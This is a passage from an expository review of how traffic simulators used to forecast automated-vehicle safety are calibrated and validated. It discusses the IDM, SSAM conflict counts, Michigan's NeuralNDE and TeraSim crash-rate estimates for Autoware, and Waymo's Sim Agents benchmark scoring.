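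The predicted gain also comes partly from reduced variation between drivers. Morando and colleagues gave automated vehicles a much narrower range of desired speeds, so these vehicles catch up with each other less often. Simulating too little variation among human drivers would therefore understate the benefit of automation, and simulating too much would overstate it. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that rule-based models such as the IDM and MOBIL capture important aggregate phenomena but struggle to reproduce the full range of individual behaviour.

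### Conflicts in a model that cannot crash

The IDM is collision-free because its drivers brake harder than necessary whenever they are late. A driver who approaches a stopped car at speed v, with a gap s, has to brake at v²/(2s) or more. When the gap is short, the largest term in the IDM's formula makes the driver brake at roughly

(v²/(2s))² / b,

where b is the comfortable braking rate. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the stopped car, the driver needs to brake at 4 m/s². With b = 2 m/s², the formula gives 8 m/s². The car slows so quickly that the braking it still needs falls back towards b, and it stops in time. If the driver first notices the stopped car at 25 m, the required braking is 8 m/s² and the formula gives 32 m/s², more than three times what a real car can do.

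IDM drivers that react continuously and can brake without limit never run into the car ahead, so replacing them with automated vehicles cannot reduce rear-end crashes. Any change has to appear in the conflicts, which may reflect the model's parameters more than danger.

An ordinary stop behind a queue illustrates this. Suppose a driver brakes steadily at b and comes to rest a distance s₀ behind the last car. At speed v, the gap is s₀ + v²/(2b). Dividing it by v gives the time to collision, and its lowest value during the stop is

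√(2s₀/b).

With b = 2 m/s² and the standstill distances that Morando and colleagues used, the lowest value is 1.22 seconds for human drivers, 0.71 for AV-1 and 0.87 for AV-2. The human driver's stop therefore counts as a conflict under the 1.5-second limit. AV-1's stop counts under both limits for automated vehicles, and AV-2's counts only under the 1-second limit. These stops count as conflicts even though none of the three drivers has done anything dangerous. With a standstill distance of 2.5 m, the lowest value is 1.58 seconds, and the same stop would not be a conflict.

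Vissim's driver model is more complicated than this, so the formula can't reproduce the Melbourne counts. It does fit AV-2's larger reduction at the junction under the 0.75-second limit, 65 per cent against 52. Morando and colleagues note that AV-2 keeps the larger distance at a standstill.

Simulators sometimes produce crashes, but usually for reasons unrelated to driving. When researchers ran the same five junctions in four simulators, vehicles drove through each other in all four, according to FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 summary of the program's validation. This happened because of how users had set up the models or because of the simulators' own logic. Papadoulis and colleagues also found times to collision of zero at every share of automated vehicles. They traced some to vehicles that changed lanes just as another vehicle appeared at the start of the road,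 and fixed this by forbidding lane changes in the first 50 m.

### Simulated conflicts and real crashes

As part of SSAM's validation, its developers simulated the morning peak at 83 signalised junctions in British Columbia and compared the simulated conflicts with real crashes from insurance claims. Differences in conflicts accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in crashes between junctions (R² = 0.41). The ranking of junctions by conflicts agreed moderately well with the ranking by crashes (correlation 0.463). There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash, though the ratio differed between types of conflict.

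Much simpler models, which predict crashes from daily traffic volumes alone, did better, accounting for 68 per cent of the variation. The comparison puts SSAM at a slight disadvantage, since the volumes covered whole days and the simulation only the morning peak. But it suggests that SSAM's 41 per cent could come from traffic volume. Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, and a simulator with the right traffic counts will reproduce that pattern whether or not its drivers are realistic.

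Forecasts about automated vehicles usually keep traffic volume the same and change the drivers. The validation therefore provides little evidence about whether the predicted reduction in conflicts would bring fewer crashes. The study by Oikonomou and Yannis, which sorted existing roads into low and high risk, has the same limitation.

Even at junctions, simulated drivers had too few crossing conflicts, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, to match the crash records. *Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures* (Hong and Abbas, 2025) cites earlier criticism that drivers in Vissim can't break traffic laws as real ones do. If so, a forecast would omit the crashes that a law-abiding automated vehicle might be best at preventing, and so understate the benefit, whereas most of the other problems in this section could exaggerate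 it.

Oikonomou, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *From conflicts to crashes*, consider it crucial to find ways of estimating crashes from simulated conflicts, because highly automated vehicles have no long crash history. Any conversion based on past crashes reflects how often human drivers in a conflict fail to avoid a crash.

### Fitting a simulator to conflicts

If a simulator fits the traffic but not the conflicts, an analyst can calibrate it to conflicts too. Fan and colleagues did this in a 2013 study of freeway merges, cited by Papadoulis and colleagues, and their simulated conflicts were similar to those observers counted on the road. Papadoulis and colleagues add that observers may disagree about what a conflict is. Essa and Sayed (2015), as summarised by Hong and Abbas, matched delays first and then rear-end conflicts. This made the simulation more accurate at one junction,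 but only a few of the fitted parameters were useful at another.

If a driver's fitted parameters change from one junction to the next, they probably compensate for local errors in the model as well as describing the driver. This is a serious problem for a forecast, because the parameters may not hold when automated vehicles change the traffic around that driver.

Hong and Abbas show how much freedom an analyst has to adjust a simulator's inputs to match target conflict counts. They replaced Vissim's car-following model with the IDM on a five-mile loop of roads in Blacksburg, Virginia, and ran 84 simulations with different values for 11 inputs. Then they fitted a statistical model to the results and adjusted the inputs until the model predicted 281 crossing, 272 rear-end and 56 lane-change conflicts, compared with targets of 280, 270 and 55.

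With 11 inputs and only three targets, many other combinations would presumably match as well. Hong and Abbas report no new simulation with the chosen values and no test on other data. Of the 11 runs they list from those behind the statistical model, seven look unusable because they set the maximum acceleration or the braking rate to zero, which makes the IDM's formula divide by zero. In the other four, rear-end conflicts ranged from 34 to 2,492, so a match at some setting is little evidence that the simulated drivers are realistic.

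### When relative comparisons survive

Defenders of these forecasts can reply that only the relative change has to be correct. If a simulator produces ten times too many conflicts both with and without automated vehicles, the percentage reduction is still correct. This is a good argument, and FHWA intended analysts to use SSAM for such relative comparisons.

Papadoulis and colleagues provide some support for it. They repeated their count with thresholds from 1 to 3 seconds, and the percentage reductions hardly changed. In Morando and colleagues' Melbourne study, a much smaller change of threshold more than doubled the reduction. The results differ because Papadoulis and colleagues changed the threshold for all vehicles, so most of the effect cancelled out, while Morando and colleagues changed it only for encounters between automated vehicles.

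The error cancels out only if it is the same in both simulations. That is most plausible when the drivers stay the same and only the road changes, for example when an agency compares a junction with and without a turning lane. Even then, the comparison may not show which design is safer. In the 2008 validation, researchers also compared 11 pairs of designs, and often one design had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones.

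The choice of simulator can matter as well. The same report gives total conflicts for single runs of two junctions in the morning and evening peaks:

| | Junction 1: morning → evening | Junction 2: morning → evening |
|---|---|---|
| Vissim | 85 → 47 | 181 → 214 |
| Aimsun | 271 → 156 | 997 → 619 |
| Paramics | 427 → 118 | 565 → 485 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 → 878 | 2,242 → 4,652 |

At junction 1, the number of morning conflicts differs by a factor of up to 25 across the four simulators, but all four produce fewer conflicts in the evening, so the relative comparison holds. At junction 2, even the direction of change differs, with conflicts falling by 38 per cent in Aimsun and doubling in TEXAS. Chance affects single runs but is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

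Automated vehicles make the condition harder to meet, because they change both the drivers and the mix of conflicts. Suppose Vissim produced six times as many lane-change conflicts on the M1 as really occur but the right number of rear-end conflicts, and that this error was the same at every share of automated vehicles. Xyntarakis and colleagues found roughly that excess of close lane changes in another simulator. Correcting the error would lower the predicted reduction in conflicts at a 25 per cent share from 37 per cent to 8 per cent, because rear-end conflicts, which rise at that share, would make up more of the total. When all vehicles are automated, the reduction would only drop from 93 to 85 per cent. This kind of error may therefore invalidate a forecast for the first years of mixed traffic, even though a forecast of a very large effect can withstand it.

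The step from conflicts to crashes similarly requires that a conflict be as likely to end in a crash with an automated vehicle as with a human driver. The M1 result leaves some room for error, since the automated vehicles' conflicts would have to be about 15 times as likely to end in a crash to cancel the whole benefit. But this margin applies only to crashes that begin as a simulated conflict. A real automated vehicle that fails to detect a stopped lorry may crash where the simulated vehicle, which has perfect information, would have passed without a conflict.

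## The University of Michigan simulator fitted to crash and near-crash statistics

The conflict forecasts relied on simulated human drivers who were never meant to crash, so nobody could check them directly against crash records. A group at the University of Michigan built simulators whose human drivers do crash, and adjusted them until the crashes were of the same types as on real roads and about as frequent. In October 2026 the group reported that an open-source driving program, tested in one of these simulators, crashed about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Crash records are more relevant to this result than traffic counts, but they are also aggregates, and simulated drivers can match them while crashing for different reasons than real drivers do.

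### Equal flow, with and without crashes

The group calls its background traffic a naturalistic driving environment, meaning that each situation should be about as common in the simulation as on the road. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) explain that an automated vehicle's crash rate is an average over the situations it meets, so a simulator with the wrong frequencies will produce the wrong crash rate.

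Yan and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway using about 8,200 hours of driving data from cars fitted with sensors. They counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions (31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side) at a given speed, gap and closing speed. The simulator then chose each driver's actions at random according to these frequencies. Small errors accumulated, as they did on Interstate 80, and the simulated speeds drifted from the real ones. The researchers therefore changed the frequencies by the smallest amount that would give the right speeds in the long run.

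The Michigan researchers compared their simulator with SUMO, using an IDM fitted to the same kind of data and the same flow of 1,360 vehicles an hour per lane. They measured the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For speeds, it was 0.15 in the new simulator and 0.76 in SUMO. For gaps, it was 0.20 and 0.66. They also sent a simple automated vehicle down 400 m of road five million times in each simulator. It crashed 276 times in the new simulator and never in SUMO.

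This case closely resembles the constructed example, with equal flows and very different collision risks. The researchers did not compare the number 276 with real crashes, so we don't know whether it is right. Some of their simplifications could also distort it. Every lane change takes one second, which gives the automated vehicle very little time to respond to a cut-in, while no background driver brakes harder than 4 m/s².

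### NeuralNDE

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) first fitted the University of Michigan simulator, NeuralNDE, to crash records in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. NeuralNDE simulates traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position 2.5 times a second, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 describe the crashes.

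The simulated vehicles are driven by a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which processes each vehicle much as a language model processes a word. It uses the last two seconds of all the vehicles' movements to calculate a probability distribution for where each one goes next, and the simulator draws at random from that distribution. During training, a second network learned to tell simulated paths from recorded ones, and the researchers used its output to correct unrealistic driving.

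Because the recordings contain very few crashes, the Transformer handles near-collisions badly and on its own would produce far too many crashes. NeuralNDE corrects this at each 0.4-second step. If the next step would make two vehicles overlap, the program either lets the crash happen, with a certain probability, or uses a third network to move the vehicles apart. This network was trained on a rule that makes vehicles repel each other.

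Yan and colleagues set this acceptance probability in two stages. They started with one value for all crashes and repeatedly multiplied it by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. When the rates agreed, they gave each crash type its own value:

acceptance for a type = common acceptance × real share of that type / simulated share.

Suppose a common acceptance of 1 per cent gives the right crash rate, but rear-end crashes make up 60 per cent of simulated crashes and 30 per cent of real ones. The acceptance for rear-end crashes then drops to 0.5 per cent. If all the other crashes are angle crashes, their acceptance rises to 1.75 per cent.

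In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 on the real roundabout. The researchers also compared several other statistics:

| Statistic | How NeuralNDE gets it |
|---|---|
| Speeds and distances between vehicles | learned from the recorded paths |
| Distance and speed of the circulating car when a driver yields | learned from the recorded paths |
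| Crash rate and crash types | set through the acceptance probabilities |
| Crash severity, from the change in speed on impact | not set directly |
| Near-misses: post-encroachment times and distances under 10 m | not set directly, but the recorded paths contain them |

The match in crash rate and types is weak evidence of realistic driving. The simulator has an adjustable probability for each crash type, so the researchers could have matched both statistics with almost any simulated drivers that sometimes produced each type. The match in severity is better evidence, because no parameter controls how fast the vehicles are going when they collide. The near-miss comparison is also informative, although it used the roundabout on which the network was trained.

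A NeuralNDE driver fails to yield because a random draw put the car in the wrong place and the program did not correct the error, whereas a real driver may fail to yield because of a glance at a phone. Yan and colleagues show three simulated crashes beside roadside images of similar real ones. The last moments look alike, but that is little evidence about whether the same things would have prevented both the simulated and the real crashes.

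### The competence test

The 2026 assessment consists of a competence test and a driving intelligence test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents both tests, which are designed for outside testers who have no access to a vehicle's software. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to Autoware.Universe, an open-source program meant to drive without human supervision under limited conditions, in this case city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and good weather.

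The competence test, which resembles a driving exam, covers 14 skills in 783 cases. The vehicle runs each case three times and fails a skill if it collides even once. For most skills, the researchers graded the cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or accelerate, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. They left out cases that were trivial or impossible.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It handled every car that cut in, but hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It collided in 56 per cent of runs in which an oncoming car turned left across its path.

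The choice of cases affects which tests Autoware passes. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also reported 6 passes out of 14, but not the same six. In that version, Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases and passed all 53 cases of turning left across traffic. In the 2026 version, it passed all 36 cut-in cases and collided in 2.6 per cent of the left-turn runs, which covered 91 cases.

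In most of these cases the other road user moves at a constant speed and does not react, so the results hardly depend on how well the researchers calibrated the traffic. For the same reason, the test cannot produce a crash rate. A vehicle that fails one case in a hundred may be dangerous or acceptable, depending on how often that case occurs.

### The driving intelligence test

The second test estimates a crash rate by putting the vehicle into continuous traffic. It runs on TeraSim, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built on top of SUMO. TeraSim adds dangerous events, such as a driver failing to yield or a pedestrian running into the road, and exchanges vehicle positions with the program that drives the automated vehicle. The simulated roads are those of Mcity, the university's test site, which has a 1,000-foot (305 m) main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

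Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, and a lap ended early if Autoware crashed. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles.

Part II compares the simulated human drivers with real ones as follows:

| Measure | Simulation | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate per million miles | 2.93 | 3.00 (all of Michigan, 2016–2021) |
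| Crash types and locations | similar mix | Ann Arbor |
| Traffic density, speeds, waiting times at lights | wide range of values | none available |

Liu and colleagues say they have no real-world data to compare directly with the simulator's density, speeds and waiting times. Most highway agencies have the opposite problem, since they can check the traffic but not the crashes. The missing traffic data matter because a crash rate depends both on how many encounters drivers have per mile and on how likely each one is to end in a crash. If the simulation had half as many encounters per mile as real streets, the researchers could still match the crash rate by making each encounter twice as likely to end in a crash. An automated vehicle tested in that simulation would meet too few drivers, and those drivers would be too reckless.

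### The drivers behind the crash rate

According to Part I, the test uses the group's earlier methods based on recorded driving. But in the 2025 version, which reports the same crash rates, number of laps and computing time, Liu and colleagues say the background drivers follow the IDM and change lanes using SUMO's default model and settings. The published crash rate therefore probably comes from ordinary traffic-simulation drivers, with mistakes added to make them crash.

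At each time step, a simulated driver has a small chance of starting to ignore one of the six nearest road users for a while. Depending on whom the driver ignores, this can cause a rear-end crash, a bad cut-in or a roundabout collision. In the 2025 version, drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs.

To match the crash records, the researchers multiply the probability of each mistake i by a factor I_i. They choose the factors that minimise

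Σ_k | Σ_i A_ki · I_i − R_k |,

where R_k is the real frequency of crash type k and A_ki is the contribution of mistake i to it. Each factor has to stay between 0.5 and 2. Doubling a mistake doesn't exactly double the crashes it causes, so they run the simulation again with the new probabilities and repeat the procedure.

According to the 2025 version, the calibration used the same 2016–2021 Michigan crash data as the comparison. The closeness of 2.93 to 3.00 therefore shows only that the fitting worked. Part II describes the agreement as "confirming the fidelity" of the environment, but confirming fidelity would require crash data that the researchers had not used for calibration.

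The target is also less certain than the close match suggests. In the TeraSim paper, Sun and colleagues gave the human crash rate as 1.86 per million miles, 61 per cent higher than the baseline in the earlier study. A rate for all of Michigan also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Mcity consists mostly of junctions. On the roundabout in the NeuralNDE study, the real rate was about 195 per million miles, or 65 times the state average. That roundabout is unusually dangerous, but the comparison suggests that the target is too low for Mcity. If so, the simulated drivers there make too few mistakes, and automated vehicles will look safer than they are.

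### Speeding up the test

At 3 crashes per million miles, even a computer simulation would have to run for a very long time to produce enough crashes by a good driver. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) solved this by making dangerous manoeuvres more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Most background vehicles drive normally, but at critical moments one of them becomes much more likely to do something dangerous.

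The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. The crash probability per lap is estimated as

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σ W(xᵢ) · P(crash | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of laps, and xᵢ describes the starting positions and everything the background drivers do in lap i. P(x) is the probability of those events in the normal simulation, and q(x) is their probability in the accelerated one. P(crash | xᵢ) is 1 if the automated vehicle crashed in that lap and 0 if it didn't. So if the accelerated simulation made a manoeuvre 1,000 times more likely, a crash that followed from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

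For example, suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 normal laps, and the automated vehicle crashes in a fifth of those laps. The true probability of a cut-in crash is 2 in 100,000 laps. The tester raises the frequency of cut-ins to 1 lap in 10. In 1,000 laps, the vehicle will face about 100 cut-ins and crash in 20 of them, and each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 laps gives 2 in 100,000, which matches the true probability. Without the added cut-ins, the tester would need a million laps to see 20 crashes. Sun and colleagues report that their method speeds up the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

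The method gives an unbiased estimate of the crash probability in P(x), the normal simulation. If dangerous cut-ins happen in 2 of 10,000 laps on the road, the true probability of a cut-in crash is 4 in 100,000, and the estimate is half of that. Running a million laps instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error, because the weights correct only for the difference between the accelerated and the normal simulation.

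To decide which manoeuvres to make more likely, the program estimates how often each would lead to a crash. The tester doesn't know how the automated vehicle works, so this estimate uses a model of a human driver instead. If the automated vehicle crashes in a situation that people handle easily, the program may not make that situation more common. The estimated crash rate can still be right on average, provided such situations remain possible, but a test of a few thousand laps could easily miss them.

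### How far to trust the factor of 1,000

The evidence strongly supports the conclusion that Autoware is a much worse driver than a human. Even if the simulator exposed it to ten times too many dangerous situations, its corrected crash rate would still be about 100 times the human rate. Its failures in the competence test also support this conclusion, and they don't depend on the calibrated traffic.

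The test also found specific faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck if another car came slightly too close in a particular position, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. A simulator can expose such a fault by producing the situation once, even if it gets the situation's real-world frequency wrong.

The same simulator would be much less conclusive for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver. If a vehicle really crashes 1.5 times as often as people do, but dangerous situations are half as common in the simulation as on the road, its estimated crash rate would be 0.75 times the human rate, and it would seem 25 per cent safer. Regulators are more likely to need help assessing vehicles like this than one that crashes every 330 miles.

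The rate also leaves out some ways a real vehicle can crash. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so missed detections could not cause a crash. The 2025 version adds that they excluded laps in which the simulation or the vehicle behaved abnormally, such as when the vehicle got stuck. A car that stops for no reason may well be hit from behind, so excluding these laps could make the estimate too low.

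### The same crashes from different causes

Crash rates, types and severities discard information just as traffic counts do, so different models of driver behaviour can reproduce the same statistics (equifinality). Part I cites a survey of real crashes in which recognition errors, such as inattention, were the critical reason in 41 per cent of cases and decision errors in 33 per cent. The simulator can produce both kinds of crash only through drivers who overlook something, so it has to represent a driver who saw the other car but misjudged the gap as one who never noticed the car.

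A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a tester. In two simulators, cars drive at 20 m/s and rear-end crashes happen when the leader brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². All followers also brake at 6 m/s² once they react. In the first simulator, the drivers who crash are attentive but only 11 m behind the leader, like the close followers in stream B. In the second, the drivers who crash keep a gap of 37 m but are distracted and react a second later than those in the first.

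| | Tailgaters | Distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | 11 m | 37 m |
| Reaction time | 1 s | 2 s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | collision at 6 m/s | collision at 6 m/s |
| Leader brakes at 5 m/s² | collision at 2.8 m/s | stops 3.7 m short |

A researcher can give both simulators the real crash rate by adjusting how many drivers tailgate or get distracted. The crashes in the two simulators also match in type and severity. But if an automated vehicle replaces the leader and brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, it makes the crashes milder in the first simulator without preventing any, and it prevents all of them in the second.

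The way TeraSim triggers mistakes can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues suggest an example condition for a rear-end crash, in which a driver may stop reacting when the vehicle ahead is within 20 m and at least 5 m/s slower. If an automated vehicle slowed down so gently that attentive followers never closed in that fast, this condition would never apply and no simulated driver would run into it, even though a real driver can look away at any time.

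### Tests on crashes left out of the fit

Fitting to crash records is still clearly better than fitting to traffic flow for estimating crash risk, because it rules out simulators whose drivers never crash or crash thousands of times too often. Traffic counts can't rule these out. If the crash types also match, the automated vehicle at least encounters drivers who fail to yield or change lanes badly in roughly the right proportions, as long as the mix of human crashes reflects the dangers the vehicle will face.

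To find out whether the simulator has the right causes of crashes, the researchers would have to predict something they had not fitted it to. Holding back a year of crash reports from the same city would be a weak test, because a simulator with the wrong causes would probably pass it too. The events before each crash would be a better test. For example, the gap just before the leader braked is enough to distinguish the simulator with tailgaters from the one with distracted drivers. The group has recorded vehicle paths for some real crashes at the Ann Arbor roundabout. It could fit a simulator to crash rates and types alone, then compare the simulated gaps, closing speeds and delays before braking with those in the recordings.

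Another good test would be to fit the probabilities of mistakes at junctions with traffic lights and then predict the crash rate at roundabouts, or to predict how crashes at one junction change when the city alters its signals. Errors that cancel out under the old conditions would be less likely to cancel out under the new ones.

The most direct test would use an automated vehicle that already has a crash record. Waymo was running robotaxis in ten US cities by early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. If Waymo let the Michigan group run its driving software in a simulator fitted only to human crashes, the group could publish the predicted rate and types of crashes for one of these cities before comparing them with the record. The prediction would also depend on how people react to an unfamiliar vehicle, which Yan and colleagues say NeuralNDE may still need to include.

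## Waymo's test of simulated road users on clips of a few seconds

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition that Waymo set up for models of background traffic. It compares simulated road users with eight-second recordings of how everyone near a vehicle moved, sampled ten times a second, whereas the Michigan group matched crash rates that sum up years of driving. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) describes the competition's rules and first results.

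Montali and colleagues wanted an alternative to two common kinds of background traffic, log replay and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In log replay, every road user repeats a recorded path, whatever the tested vehicle does. The researchers write that this makes drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because replayed drivers never give way. Drivers that follow the IDM, by contrast, are too accommodating.

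### Recorded scenes and simulated futures

Each clip lasts 9.1 seconds and comes from a 20-second recording. A team receives a map and the first 1.1 seconds of movement, and its model produces 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The 2023 test covered 44,520 clips. Teams also have to simulate the Waymo vehicle, but with a separate model, so that a developer could later replace that model with real driving software.

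The score measures how likely the recorded movements are according to the simulation. In 2023 it had nine components. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interactions: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision. The last two are distance to the road edge and leaving the road.

For speed, the organisers pool a car's simulated speeds from all 32 futures and all time steps into one histogram. They then look up L_t, the share of the histogram in the same bin as the recorded speed at time t, and average over the T time steps:

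speed score = exp[(1/T) · Σ ln L_t].

If a quarter of the simulated speeds at some moment fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, that moment scores 0.25. The total score is a weighted average of the nine components over all clips, with collisions and leaving the road given double weight.

Even an exact copy of the recording cannot score 1. If a real car spends half the clip in one speed bin and half in another, a simulator that copies it perfectly in all 32 futures scores 0.5 for speed. The table shows some results from 2023.

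| | Time to collision | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.737 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
| Best entry | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

The time-to-collision component barely separates good models from absurd ones, although a safety analyst would look at it first. Most road users in a clip are probably not closing in on anyone, so the component is easy to score well on.

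### Later scores and what they reward

The 2025 version of the score also penalises unrealistic behaviour at red lights and calculates time to collision for vehicles only, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, so its results are not comparable with those from 2023. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 for its own model, one of the highest published and just ahead of the 0.7857 for a rival, RLFTSim. On the 2025 test server, simulated road users that keep their speed and direction score 0.3985, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

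Differences as small as the one between the two leaders may mean very little. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 clips from the training data and found a collision in 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3 per cent. Since the clips show ordinary driving, nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors. At 30 mph, the Waymo vehicle would cover about 3,000 miles in the whole 2023 test set, and at the rate in the 100-car study it would have 0.6 near-crashes over that distance. The other road users add more, but real collisions are still likely to be far rarer than false ones.

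Collisions and departures from the road now make up half of the score. To test the effect of this weighting, Cornelisse copied the recorded movements exactly but marked every collision and departure as not having happened. This copy scored 0.72, which would put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

The score also ignores when things happen. Suppose a driver slows from 10 to 5 m/s and speeds up again. The pooled speeds and accelerations are the same whether the driver slows after one second or after five, even though the later slowdown may come too late to prevent a crash. And it counts ten collisions in one simulated future the same as one.

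A model can also score higher by being too careful. In 2023, several teams searched for simulated futures without collisions. Montali and colleagues note that this could trim the tail of the distribution, since some real drivers are distracted. If a team discards simulated futures in which the tested vehicle caused the collision, the vehicle will look safer than it is.

A model can score high on Waymo's test without crashing at a realistic rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded drivers scored 0.755. Models trained by self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by driving among copies of themselves, scored lower, at up to 0.725, but collided less often. On a second dataset, nuPlan, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.14 per cent and the next-best model 23.91 per cent. Simulated traffic like this cannot be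 used to estimate the human crash rate, which is a few per million miles.

### What eight seconds leave out

A stop-and-go wave moving at 17 km/h travels 38 m in eight seconds. In a lane with 60 vehicles per kilometre, it passes two or three cars. The test could therefore give good scores both to simulated drivers who would amplify a slowdown into a jam and to those who would absorb it. Vehicles out of sight at the start never appear, so nobody joins the back of a queue or emerges from behind a parked lorry.

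Hickert and colleagues note that clips of 9 to 20 seconds are too short to specify where traffic comes from and goes to, or to observe how it develops. Other benchmarks have the same limit. *Argus* (2026) describes one called AlpaSim, whose scenes last about 20 seconds on one track and 5.5 seconds on the other.

In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) converted Waymo's scenes for SUMO and then ran three simulators for a minute instead of eight seconds.

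| | Score over 8 s | Collision rate over 60 s | Off-road rate over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (learned) | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 (learned) | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO (rules) | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots scored better than SUMO on the short test but collided more than 50 times as often on the long one. Liang attributes such failures to errors that accumulate as a learned model responds to its own earlier output. In one scene, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and several collided.

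SUMO's low rates are weaker evidence of realism than they look, because its rules keep vehicles on the road network and at a distance from each other. A minute is also too short to show how congestion develops. The waves on the German A5 came ten minutes apart, and the simulated waves on Interstate 24 disappeared only on longer roads and over longer periods. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REARL*, similarly found that simulated highway traffic started out realistic but gradually moved away from the real data.

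### One recording, two possible drivers

Rahmani and colleagues distinguish two goals for a realistic simulator. Statistical fidelity means that simulated traffic has the same statistics as real traffic. Counterfactual validity means that simulated road users react plausibly when the tested vehicle does something it did not do in the recording. A safety test requires counterfactual validity because new driving software will behave differently from whatever drove the vehicle in the recording.

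Suppose a Waymo vehicle and the car behind it are both doing 20 m/s, 50 m apart. In the recording, the Waymo vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s² after 3 seconds. The driver behind has plenty of room and waits until 5 seconds, then brakes equally hard. The two-second delay shortens the gap by 40 m, so the car stops 10 m behind the Waymo vehicle.

Now an engineer tests new software that starts braking at 1 second. In a replay, the car behind still starts braking at 5 seconds. It needs a gap of 80 m but has only 50 m, so it hits the Waymo vehicle at 15.5 m/s. But a real driver who had waited only because the vehicle ahead was far away would have noticed the earlier braking and stopped in time, so the replay shows a serious crash that would not happen.

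A model that reacts to the Waymo vehicle avoids this mistake, but it may brake sooner than the real driver would have. The recording would look the same if the driver had been reading a phone and had looked up at 5 seconds. With the new software running the Waymo vehicle, that driver would look up too late and, even with emergency braking at 8 m/s², would hit it at 8.9 m/s.

| Car behind | Waymo vehicle brakes at 3 s (recorded) | Waymo vehicle brakes at 1 s (new software) |
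|---|---|---|
| Replay | stops 10 m short | collision at 15.5 m/s |
| Driver who saw there was room | stops 10 m short | stops 10 m short |
| Driver who looks up at 5 s | stops 10 m short | collision at 8.9 m/s |

All three rows match the recording, so this clip gives no reason to prefer one over another. The challenge does little to distinguish them either. It also scores the simulated Waymo vehicle on how closely it imitates the recorded one, so most of the simulated futures stay close to what happened.

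A large set of recordings helps because the vehicle ahead brakes earlier in some clips and later in others, and a model whose drivers ignored this timing would fit badly. But the drivers also differ between clips. Someone who keeps a 50 m gap may be more cautious than average, or less attentive, which makes the effect of the gap hard to separate from the effect of the driver. Distracted drivers are also so rare that a model can leave them out with almost no loss in score.

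According to Rahmani and colleagues, no current method that learns from passively recorded driving offers a principled guarantee of counterfactual validity. They suggest collecting data with automated vehicles that deliberately vary their driving to see how people respond. Montali and colleagues propose the smaller step of having the organisers run each entry with driving software that the entrants do not control. This would expose simulated road users that do not react at all, but the organisers would still need recordings of people near vehicles running that software to judge whether the reactions are realistic.

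*Apollo World* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Baidu, shows how much these reactions matter. Baidu ran the same robotaxi software in recorded scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with learned road users that react. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 7.7 to 1.1 per cent.

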